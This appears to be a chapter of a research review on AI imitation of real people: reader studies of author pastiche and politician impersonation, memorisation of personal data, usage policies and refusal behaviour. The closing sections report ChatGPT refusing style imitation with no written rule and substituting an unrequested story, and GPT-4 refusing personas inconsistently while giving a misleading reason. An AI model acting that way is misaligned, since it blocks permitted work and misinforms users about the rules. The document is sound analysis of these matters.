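Readers may judge an imitation differently depending on whether they are asked how much they like it, how closely it matches the person's style, or whether they believe the person wrote it. If a novelist is known for half-page sentences, readers may prefer an imitation with short, clear ones because it is less like the novelist. A good parody can be faithful to the style even though nobody believes the novelist wrote it. And readers may believe that a politician wrote a bland message of condolence simply because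 nothing in it seems wrong.

### Blind paired comparisons and odds ratios

In a blind paired comparison, a reader sees two passages without knowing who or what wrote them and chooses one. The tester randomizes the order so that a habit of picking the passage on the left doesn't favour either source. The result is only relative, so the winning passage may still be a poor imitation.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used this method to compare AI imitations of well-known authors with imitations by human writers. It reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread.

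The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, in this case the AI passage's odds by the human passage's. Because readers must choose exactly one of the two, the human passage's odds are (1 − p) / p, and so

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

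p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For an odds ratio of 8.16, the square root is about 2.86, so p = 2.86 / 3.86, or about 74%. Mistakenly treating 8.16 as ordinary odds gives 8.16 / 9.16, or 89%. An odds ratio of 1 means readers chose each side equally often, and a value below 1 means they favoured the human writers.

### Fifty authors, 28 trained writers and three models

The 50 authors ranged from Virginia Woolf and Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang and Sally Rooney. For each one, the researchers prepared a prompt with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage. The task was to turn the summary into a new passage of up to 450 words in the author's style.

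The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading US master's programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three different writers imitated each author, for a total of 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now far behind the best models, received the same prompts.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. The training data excluded the passage that the human writers had to recreate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions.

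The 28 writers also served as trained readers, though they never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees but no special training in literature judged the same pairs. Readers saw the two competing versions whether they were judging style or quality, but saw the author's original passage only for questions about style.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
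|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, closer in style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Trained, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers strongly favoured the human writers over the prompted models, but favoured the fine-tuned models over the same writers. When the models were only prompted, general readers had no clear preference on style and thought the AI passages were better written. General readers also agreed with one another much less than trained readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on style after fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.54 for trained readers.

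Readers judged style and quality differently for some authors. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of style comparisons but 49% of quality comparisons, while the imitation of Tony Tulathimutte won 18% on style and 56% on quality. Each figure is based on a single AI passage, so it is weak evidence of how hard that author is to imitate in general. The main result is more reliable because the AI passage won most of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors.

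### How fair the contest was

The fine-tuned models were trained on far more of each author's work than the human writers had to draw on, which was 20 excerpts plus whatever they had read before. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts, including the rest of the book the test passage came from. As in the IMPersona chats, the study can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of having more data. But among the 30 authors, those with more training text were no easier to imitate, even though the amount ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens.

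The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages, and they generated a new passage if the first one copied the original or left out part of the summary. This is a reasonable way to test what a careful user could produce, but it probably raised the scores for writing quality.

Readers judged style by how closely an imitation matched one original passage, which they had in front of them, so they could answer without having read any of the author's books. Someone who knew all the books might have judged differently, for example if an imitation matched that passage but used an expression the author avoids everywhere else.

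### Did fine-tuning work by removing AI habits?

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning removing recognizable AI habits, such as clichés, that had put readers off. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were also less likely to choose passages with higher detector scores.

That second finding mostly restates the fact that trained readers preferred the human passages. The detector scored nearly all the human passages close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages close to 1, so its score was little more than a label for whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. In the statistical model, moving from 0 to 1 on the detector changed the log-odds of winning by −1.85 for style and −2.01 for quality. Comparing AI passages directly with human ones gives nearly identical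 figures of −1.85 and −2.02.

A better test is whether particular writing habits explain the detector's effect on trained readers' choices. The researchers measured cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. It accounted for 16.4% of the effect, and three measured features together accounted for 25.4%. Other AI habits, such as explaining too much, may be responsible for some of the roughly three quarters left unexplained.

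The results for general readers are the biggest problem for this account. These readers did not rate detectable AI text lower on style, yet the share who chose the AI passage rose from 51% to 80% after fine-tuning. Removing habits they didn't mind can hardly explain the rise. More likely, the fine-tuned models had learned more about how the authors write.

Gemini's prompted imitation of Junot Díaz contained stock images such as "a life raft in a sea of your own making". The fine-tuned version had fewer of these, and it also had Spanish slang and joking asides in brackets, as Díaz's original does. All three trained readers chose the fine-tuned version over Gemini's.

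Researchers could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on books by other novelists. That should remove many AI habits without teaching the model the target's style. If readers still found this model's imitations much closer to the target's style than the prompted imitations, the habits would explain most of the reversal.

### The follow-up and the writers' reactions

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same contest with 131 general readers and counted the majority verdict on each pair. Most trained readers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning, and the AI passage in 62.2% afterwards. For style, most preferred the human passage in 72.0% of pairs before fine-tuning, and the AI passage in 81.1% afterwards.

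These figures come from the same passages and trained readers, so they are not independent confirmation. Majority voting also exaggerates a preference. If three readers each independently chose the AI passage 74% of the time, the majority would choose it about 83% of the time. The 81.1% is therefore not a stronger result than the 74% in the table.

When explaining their judgments, general readers often praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though Wallace was known for long sentences. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice and about how particular images or sentences worked.

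A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers took part in interviews. Each received ten pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred the AI version to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred the AI version to somebody else's. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognizing AI writing. Another, who had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay, now had "doubts about my own grasp over language". A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?"

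Some writers questioned their own standards. One worried about having chosen the more readable passage over the more unusual one, and another compared AI's uniform voice to the sameness that writing programmes encourage. Others defended writing as a way of thinking, whatever the quality of the result. One expected human authors to keep their readers because people want a name attached to creative work. All 15 pairs were ones that AI had won, so the interviews may have overstated its success.

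The blind comparisons don't test whether that last writer is right, since no reader knew which passages were by AI. The same is true of a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as support, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text. Readers might choose differently in a bookshop if they saw on the cover that a model had written the book.

Also, no one asked readers whether the named author had written a passage. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognized them or found them online. Readers therefore compared imitations only with each other, and doing well in that comparison is easier than passing as the author.

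### Public figures on a debate programme

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, came closer to testing belief. They took 520 answers by 112 panellists from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer each question as the panellist who had answered it. The prompt contained the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article but no samples of how the person speaks.

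The 948 participants were a representative sample of British adults, and they thought every answer came from the programme. They rated the answers' authenticity on a five-point scale. When they saw one answer at a time, they rated the AI answers as more authentic than the real ones, with an effect size of 0.66 (the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation). The AI answers' advantage was much larger for relevance (1.23) and coherence (1.25). When participants saw both answers side by side, the effect for authenticity shrank to 0.22.

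The final version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), uses the same data from June 2024. It reports the authenticity effects as rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.28, so the change from 0.66 to 0.55 doesn't mean the effect became weaker.

In another part of the study, the researchers attributed real answers to other panellists chosen at random and showed participants a short biography of the supposed speaker. Participants rated these answers as less authentic than both the correctly attributed answers and the AI ones. But if the biography names a party, that may be enough for participants to notice that a Conservative's answer has been attributed to a Labour politician. A harder control would use an answer by another member of the same party, to test whether GPT-4 Turbo had imitated the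 individual or only the party line.

The researchers also defined "authentic" as both the likelihood that the speaker really gave the answer and the degree to which the speaker could have given it. A person might think an answer entirely typical of a politician and still doubt that it is genuine. Participants had no reason for such doubts, because they believed all the answers were real. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how plausible the answers were than of how well people detect fakes.

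The real answers were also at a disadvantage because they were transcripts of people speaking live on television, while the model produced tidy prose. The researchers ruled out length and spelling mistakes as explanations, but a well-organized answer may still seem more like what a politician ought to say. The real speakers used phrases such as "I think" far more often, and the model used a more varied vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. Participants did not judge the AI answers less favorably for these differences, although Zeng and Nini suspected that a varied vocabulary helped verification programs reject GPT-4o's imitations.

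### Believable answers with the wrong opinions

Participants judged about half of the AI answers to differ in content from the real ones. Herbold and colleagues compared 50 of these AI answers with the real ones and found that 13 took a different position. In another 14 cases, only the AI answer addressed the question. They estimate that about 13% of all the AI answers took a different position from the real speaker's. They also found no notable link between how closely an AI answer matched the real one in content and how authentic it seemed, so an answer can be believable while misrepresenting the person's opinion.

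*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes the same danger. Models playing real members of the parliament sometimes used true details from a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. A reader who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest.

Other work on politicians has mostly compared texts instead of asking readers about them. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) compares the style and rhetoric of real and generated speeches. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) studies presuppositions, which present a claim as something the audience already accepts. For example, a promise to "stop the decline" presupposes a decline. ChatGPT used many presuppositions,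 as politicians do, but used them more uniformly. Such comparisons can reveal weaknesses in an imitation, but not whether voters would notice them.

Researchers could test belief directly by showing readers one text at a time, warning them that some are imitations, and asking whether the named person wrote each one. They would also need to include genuine texts as a baseline, as IMPersona did with chats. For a novelist, the genuine texts should be unpublished so readers can't recognize them. For a politician, prepared statements would be a fairer comparison with a model's prose than live television answers.

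## How memorized personal data contributes to imitation

Some of the imitations described so far needed very little information from the user. GPT-4 Turbo imitated *Question Time* panellists from a one-paragraph biography, and Claude Opus 5.5 imitated some Reddit users from a username and the name of a forum. The models supplied the rest, either from what they had stored about the person or by guessing from what they had learned about people in general. The difference matters for limiting imitation because removing a person's data from training can affect only what the model has stored about them.

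### Strings, retellings and facts

Suppose a local newspaper interviewed Marta, the retired bus driver, and a model trained on the article. Verbatim memorization means the model can reproduce an exact string from its training text, such as Marta's remark "I never left anyone stood in the rain". Approximate memorization means it can produce the same content in other words. For example, its imitation of Marta might say that she always waited for passengers in bad weather. A stored association links a person, a property and a value, such as Marta, sister, Jean. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats such an association as personal data if someone could recover it from the model.

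Verbatim memorization gives an imitation the person's real catchphrases and quotations, but these soon run out, and using them is copying. Approximate memorization provides anecdotes and arguments, and stored associations provide facts that an acquaintance might check. The latter two are therefore the most useful for persona imitation.

In *SoK*, a survey of the subject, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) also list writing style among the things a model can memorize. They note that mimicking a person's word choice and sentence structure, unlike repeating a fact, takes some generalization. A model might therefore write like a novelist without being able to recite a sentence from the novels. Style imitation depends most on this kind of memory, which is hard to measure because there is no particular string or fact to look for.

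(Gupta and Ishihara also use the word "memorisation" for Gemini 3 Pro's copying from its prompt, but that copying is no evidence of what the model's weights store.)

### How often models reproduce contact details

Exact strings are the easiest memorized personal data to test for. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then prompted Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens that came just before each item in the original document, and tested whether the models reproduced the item exactly.

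| Item | Number tested | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 142 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| All | 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

(The numbers tested and the combined phone figures follow from the published percentages.)

The phone figures are the least reliable, since 4.2% is only six phone numbers. Pythia is also small and old, but few developers of newer models publish their training text, so outsiders can't run the same check on most of them.

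The study is relevant to imitation because it suggests that models can store exact details about ordinary people and that larger models store more. However, reproducing an email address is not itself imitation, and an impostor would seldom have the text that preceded the address on a web page.

### Why size and repetition matter

Each time a text appears in training, the model's weights shift slightly towards predicting it. Training on other texts then shifts the weights in other directions, so a single appearance usually has little lasting effect, while the effects of repeated appearances build up. A model with more weights can store more details of particular texts alongside the general patterns of language.

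*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how size and repetition affect memorization. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and added texts such as artificial biographies to the training data. They chose at random how often each text would appear, from never to 256 times, so the texts that appeared more often were not systematically easier to memorize for some other reason.

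The larger model memorized texts after fewer repetitions. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set. When the added texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model no longer had them memorized at the end.

After 16 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection filled in missing biographical details with almost 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. This matters for imitation because users who ask for a celebrity's voice often give only the name.

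At high repetition levels, the 8-billion-weight model was better at answering questions that identified a person only by name if it had trained on paraphrases of the person's biography instead of identical copies. Famous people's lives are likewise retold online many times in different words.

The researchers also added conversations under random usernames, each written to fit a short description of a character. The models memorized the conversations, but when asked which of ten descriptions fitted a username, they did little better than chance. They were better at picking the username that fitted a description, with a best accuracy of 34% for conversations repeated 64 times. A model that has memorized what somebody wrote evidently can't always connect it to the kind of person they are.

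Repetition in the training text probably also explains why models reproduce popular books more easily. *Memorization* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B came closest to reproducing widely copied books such as *Alice in Wonderland*. But when Wei and colleagues added passages from popular and unpopular books to the training text equally often, the models memorized them about equally well.

How much a model memorizes depends on more than its size and how often a text is repeated in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that larger models generally memorize more, and that some have memorized entire books, such as *Harry Potter*. But similarly sized models from different developers memorized different amounts of the same book, even when there was strong evidence that all of them had trained on it.

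### What a model associates with a name

Staufer tests whether a model has stored a fact about someone by measuring the probability the model assigns to a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". The test then replaces Paris with each of 100 false values of the same type and compares the probabilities.

A simple ranking would favour common answers, since a model may rate "actor" as a likelier job than "logician" for almost anyone. Staufer therefore also measures each sentence with a generic subject ("This person") and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". With the settings in the study, the generic subject cancels out of the formula, leaving

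s(h, v) = average of NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns a sentence a higher probability. Here h is the person's name, h̃ is a scrambled version of it, and v is the value being tested.

Suppose a model gives "biologist" a probability of 2% after Jane Doe's name and 0.5% after each scrambled name. The score for "biologist" is ln(0.02 / 0.005), or about 1.39. If "nurse" has a probability of 5% after her name and after every scrambled name, its score is 0. "Nurse" is more probable than "biologist", but only the probability of "biologist" rises with her name. The model passes if a true value has the highest score.

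Staufer tested 15 models on five basic facts about each of 200 people, using 11 wordings per fact. On a strict score, Llama 3.1 8B got 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the paper describes the score both as the share of wordings the model passed and as a requirement to pass all 11.

When one successful wording was enough, the same model's rate for well-known people rose above 80% on every fact. This lenient count is arguably closer to what an imitator could get by asking repeatedly, but it also gives the model more chances to succeed by luck. With 100 false values and one true one, random ranking would put the true value first at least once in 11 independent attempts about 10% of the time.

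Even the lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, a public database, so we can't infer much from these results about someone like Marta. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the test for commercial models and tried it with 303 EU residents. GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

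A model can often guess these attributes from a name. The researchers also tested 100 invented names, and most models gave far less consistent answers for them than for famous people. This is good evidence that the models have stored facts about famous people, but it doesn't show how many of the correct answers about ordinary people came from memory. A correct guess is as useful to an imitator as a memorized fact, and removing the person's data from training would not prevent the model from guessing.

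### How much of the apparent leakage comes from cues

Hartmann and colleagues describe separating memorization from inference by training a second model on the same data without the person's record. If only the first model can supply the missing detail, it memorized that detail. Training large models twice is expensive, so most studies use less direct evidence.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many such studies mistake pattern completion for memory. Their cue-controlled framework measures how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

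c = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

If a page lists a fax number that shares its first nine digits with a ten-digit phone number, c is 0.9. A model that produces the phone number may have changed only the fax number's last digit, so the researchers count a success as evidence of memorization only when c is low.

One study tested three mGPT models, whose training text is public, in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each item in training, the largest model reproduced 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. The overlap between an email address and the preceding text averaged 0.90 for addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. The model got almost no addresses right when the overlap was below 0.5.

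The researchers also wrote prompts that gave a person's name or other contact details without the original text. About 80% of the email addresses the models recovered were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the owner's name. A model can guess such an address without having seen it. The models recovered only a few phone numbers, all in Russian data, and the digits of each were part of an email address in the prompt. High overlap between the prompt and the answer raised the probability of the right answer about as much for items outside the training text as for items in it.

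This is a serious objection to the Pythia result. Subramani and colleagues did not control for overlap, and a model can infer most of a typical work email address from a page that has just named the person and their employer. Larger models may also be better at completing such patterns, so memorization may not account for the whole increase from 2.7% to 13.6%.

The objection applies more to some personal data than to others. The mGPT models are old, and most of the contact details probably appeared only a few times in training. The low-overlap rule also excludes any case where a name both hints at an address and helps the model recall it. In the *Hubble* experiment, accuracy rose with the number of copies even though the prompts kept the same format, so cues in the prompt can't explain the rise. There is strong evidence that models memorize facts repeated many times in training, but little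 evidence that they memorize many details that appeared once or twice.

### Recognizing authors from memorized books

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) gave Llama 3 8B excerpts of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors and asked who had written each one. Without extra training, it named the right author for 33% of the excerpts, and for 88% of those by Charles Dickens. It did better on more famous authors. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with the length of an author's Wikipedia page, which the study used as a measure of fame.

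Hicke and Mimno take this as a sign that the model had memorized many of the books. They assume the model was unlikely to have learned every author's style, which is plausible for such a small model but not proven. Names in the excerpts could also have helped, since a model may associate Mr Pickwick with Dickens without having memorized the sentence.

Flan-T5 XL, an older model, named the right author for only one excerpt. After fine-tuning on other excerpts by the same authors, it named the right author for novels not used in fine-tuning about 6.5 times as often as chance, so it had evidently learned something about their styles. Recognizing an author can therefore depend partly on memorized books and partly on features that the author's books share.

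Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on authors' books can bring back memorized text that safety training had suppressed. The fine-tuned models reproduced long passages word for word, including some by authors whose books were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Does memorization make imitations better?

Existing evidence shows that models store text and facts about people, but it does not show that this improves their imitations. The closest evidence on imitating real people's writing is Desai and colleagues' Reddit experiment, in which Claude Opus 5.5 produced recognizable imitations almost only of accounts it already knew. The researchers could not control what the model had learned about each account, so familiar users may have been easier to imitate for other reasons, such as an unusual favourite subject.

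Li and colleagues compared prompts that contained only a public figure's name with prompts that also contained a profile from Wikipedia. Adding the profile raised GPT-4.1's score on factual questions by only 0.1 points. The model had probably already memorized most of the useful facts in the profile, though the profile may not have contained the answers.

Giving the model real interview answers helped more than giving it a profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the judges, rated from 1 to 5 how closely the content of the model's replies matched that of the real ones. The average was 2.60 when the model had only the person's name, 2.62 with the profile, and 2.94 with 100 relevant answers from earlier interviews. So even for people with extensive public records, what the model had memorized didn't replace samples of their answers.

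Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how names affect imitations of fictional characters by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder and keeping the rest of the description. GPT-4o's average score for staying true to the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by 0.02, which was not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1 405B's hardly changed.

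These scores may underestimate the effect, because the researchers did not hide other characters' names. A model can probably recognize Harry Potter from a description that mentions his friends Ron and Hermione. But unlike real people, characters in novels may have their entire lives in a book that the model has memorized.

The evidence is more direct for image generators. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that generated faces hardly resembled people who had few pictures in the training data, and that the resemblance increased with the number of pictures. No published study appears to have varied how much of a real person's writing a language model trains on and then measured how well the model imitates them. The link between memorization and better imitation in text is therefore inferred.

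### A test that separates memory from samples

Testers who can't retrain a model can still estimate how much it relies on memory by changing the prompt. They can run the same writing task with only the target's name, only samples of the target's writing, both, or neither. As in the authorship tests, every prompt should also contain a summary of a held-out text by the target.

The tester should include both well-known and little-known people, and texts from before and after the model's training data cutoff. A model can't have memorized a text written after the cutoff, but it may still have learned the author's style from earlier work. The tester must turn off web search, or the model could look up the newer texts.

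The scores in this table are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the imitation is closer in style to the real text.

| Target and date of text | Neither | Name only | Samples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before | 40 | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Well-known, after | 40 | 54 | 57 | 65 |
| Little-known, before | 40 | 41 | 56 | 57 |
| Little-known, after | 40 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

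For well-known people's older texts, the name alone adds 62 − 40 = 22 points. Adding the name to samples raises the score by only 70 − 58 = 12 points, because the samples already contain some of the information the model has memorized. The 12 points are therefore the better estimate of what memory adds for an imitator who has samples.

For texts written after the training data ended, the name alone adds 14 points (54 − 40), 8 fewer than for older texts. That difference may come from memory of the particular older texts. It is unlikely that the newer texts were harder to imitate, for instance because the writers' styles had changed, since the samples would then probably have helped less too. The samples add 17 points for the newer texts and 18 for the older ones.

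In this invented case, a little-known person's name adds at most one point while samples of their writing add about 16, so filtering or unlearning their data would barely hinder an imitator who has such samples.

Several things could distort the results:

- **Guesses from the name.** A name can suggest a person's sex, age or nationality. The tester should repeat the name-only condition with similar invented names and subtract any gain they produce. These names must not belong to anyone notable, so *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) checked its control names against Wikidata.
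- **Recognition from the samples.** A recent model may work out who wrote an anonymous sample and then use its memory of that person. The tester should ask the model in a separate session who wrote the samples, and report the targets it recognizes separately.
- **Recognition from the summary.** The plot of a famous novel can identify its author even when the prompt contains neither a name nor samples. This would raise the baseline and make the effect of memory look smaller than it is.
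- **Copying.** A high score for an older text may mean that the model has recited it, so the overlap count should cover the original as well as the samples.

Testers can adapt the design for persona imitation by replacing the writing task with questions that the target has answered publicly. They would compare answers the target gave before and after the training cutoff, and subtract the population's average answer, as in tests of digital twins.

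Some models may refuse to imitate a named person but still continue in the style of samples with no name attached. The tester should count refusals separately, because scoring them as poor imitations would make the model appear to have memorized very little.

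## Limiting imitation by refusing requests

Even if a model can imitate someone, its developer can forbid certain uses in the terms of service, train the model to decline them, or block them with separate software. These limits work best when a request names the target or reveals an intention to deceive, but users can get many imitations without doing either.

### What the published rules prohibit

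OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, list "impersonation" among prohibited ways to manipulate or deceive people, along with fraud and spam. A separate privacy rule bans using someone's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". Its examples are photorealistic images and voices, and it is unclear whether a writing style also counts as a likeness. OpenAI makes no explicit exception for parody, but because impersonation appears in a list about deception, the ban probably isn't meant to cover openly labelled jokes.

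Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more explicitly distinguishes deceptive impersonation from other imitation. It bars users from impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, and tools for large-scale impersonation. This version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

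Character.AI lets users create and share chatbots. Under its rule, as quoted by ConductAtlas, users may not use the name, likeness or persona of a private individual or public figure "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". The rule is mainly about consent, so a bot could break it even if everyone who talks to it knows it is a bot.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
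| Labelled parody of a politician | No explicit exemption | Exempt | Depends on what is "permissible" |
| Private role-play with a real person | No specific rule | Exempt if clearly disclosed as fiction | Needs permission or a permissible context |
| Draft in the user's own style | No rule against it | No rule against it | Users can permit it themselves |
| Story in a living author's style | No specific rule | No specific rule | Quoted rule doesn't mention style |
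| Message meant to pass as another person's | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

OpenAI and Anthropic also prohibit infringing other people's intellectual property, which could cover a story that copies an author's sentences.

Having a model write in one's own style is more complicated when the model also sends the messages, because Anthropic requires AI agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI. If Marta reads a draft and sends it to her friend, the message is hers. But an agent that answered him on its own would apparently have to tell him it was an AI, which would rule out the undetectable assistant that Wellyanto and colleagues imagined.

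Digital twins may be restricted by rules that don't mention imitation. OpenAI prohibits profiling people by their personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes about them. A twin built to predict how a real person would answer questions about religion or politics comes close to doing this, even if it never writes in the person's name.

### Refusing to write like an author

ChatGPT began refusing to imitate authors' styles in July 2026, although OpenAI has no published rule against it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes the change. On July 15, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By July 27, the technology site Ars Technica had found that ChatGPT also declined to write like Charles Dickens or Ernest Hemingway.

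Of the other chatbots in the audit, Perplexity also refused to write like a living author and suggested something else. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini complied without any. The audit covered only 35 responses, an average of seven per chatbot, which is enough to show that the products behaved differently but not to estimate how often each one refuses.

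The Next Web infers that OpenAI changed its restriction from living authors to authors still in copyright. It bases this on a test reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, in which ChatGPT declined to imitate Agatha Christie and gave copyright as the reason. But ChatGPT also refused to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels have long been out of copyright, so this can't be the whole rule. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, had no rule on authors' styles when the refusals began. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't include authors' styles among the main changes in an August 18 update. Without a written rule, a tester can't tell whether refusing to imitate Dickens is a mistake or the intended behaviour.

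ChatGPT often offers a substitute when it refuses. In *Copyright win*, Hajdari (2026) describes how ChatGPT declined a request for the style of John Steinbeck, then wrote an unrequested 750-word story set in the Depression, using what it called broader qualities such as stark naturalism and economic hardship. Steinbeck's work has those qualities, so the story may still have imitated him. Early testers thought such substitutes read flatter than the originals, but that is only an impression. An authorship verification program would provide a better check. It could compare the author's own writing with both the substitute and a story written from the same plot with no author mentioned. If the two stories scored the same, the refusal would have removed the imitation as well as the name.

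### Where a refusal can act

Developers can train the model itself to refuse, using examples of requests to decline. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Trained refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, but whether the model refuses depends on how the user words the request, and changing the refusals requires more training.

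System instructions are text that a developer puts before the user's conversation. They are quick to change and can differ between products that use the same model. A history app for schools, for example, could allow pupils to question Abraham Lincoln but not a serving president.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the user. Anthropic has real-time safeguards that can block some outputs, and it tells users that a block doesn't necessarily mean they broke the rules. Filters can be crude. In 2024, one made ChatGPT stop when it reached certain people's names, and several of those people had complained of defamation. Willison noted that this filter affected the consumer apps but not the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

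The new refusals appeared shortly after OpenAI began introducing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026. They could have come from the model's training, new instructions or a filter. A tester could narrow this down by sending the same requests to the same model through the API, without the app's instructions. If the model complied there, the refusals in the app would probably come from the instructions or a filter.

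Companies can also act against the user. Anthropic may warn people it suspects of breaking its policy, slow down their access or close their accounts. These measures can deal with conduct that no single request reveals, such as sending a hundred harmless-looking emails in a hundred different people's names, but they usually come after some of the emails have gone out.

### Removing characters after they appear

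On a site where users make the characters, the operator can also delete a character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In March 2025 her lawyers found several chatbots on the site that used her son's name and picture, and Character.AI removed them.

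The family's lawyers found the bots, but most families have no lawyers to search a website for them. The site could automatically check the names of new characters against a list of celebrities, but a private person's name is hard to tell from an invented one. If somebody made a character called Marta, a retired bus driver with a sister in Hull, nothing in the description would show that she was real. The site could add her name to the list after a complaint, but by then other users might have talked to the character for weeks. The list would also block invented characters and other real people with the same name.

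### How often models refuse

The best measurements of refusal come from older models. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) told seven models to adopt each of 162 personas, including real political figures, and then gave them questionnaires and other tasks. One task measured attitudes such as altruism and racist beliefs with 27 questions, each worded in 31 ways, for a total of 837 prompts per persona.

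On this task, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 refused 191 of 837 prompts (22.82%) when told to be Rosa Luxemburg, the socialist killed in 1919, and 819 (97.85%) when told to be Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician who died in 2008. When it refused, it wrote that it couldn't answer as Haider "or any other real person". That reason applies equally to Luxemburg, but the model answered most prompts as her.

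Luz de Araujo and Roth accept that refusing to play some political figures more often may be desirable, since a model playing a fascist leader is more likely to produce something harmful. Even so, the explanation misled the user about the rule. Other differences in refusal rates are harder to defend. On the same task, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse to be a "black person" as an "african-american person", and three times as likely to refuse to be a "homosexual person" as a "gay person". A tester who tried only one wording could therefore get a very unrepresentative rate.

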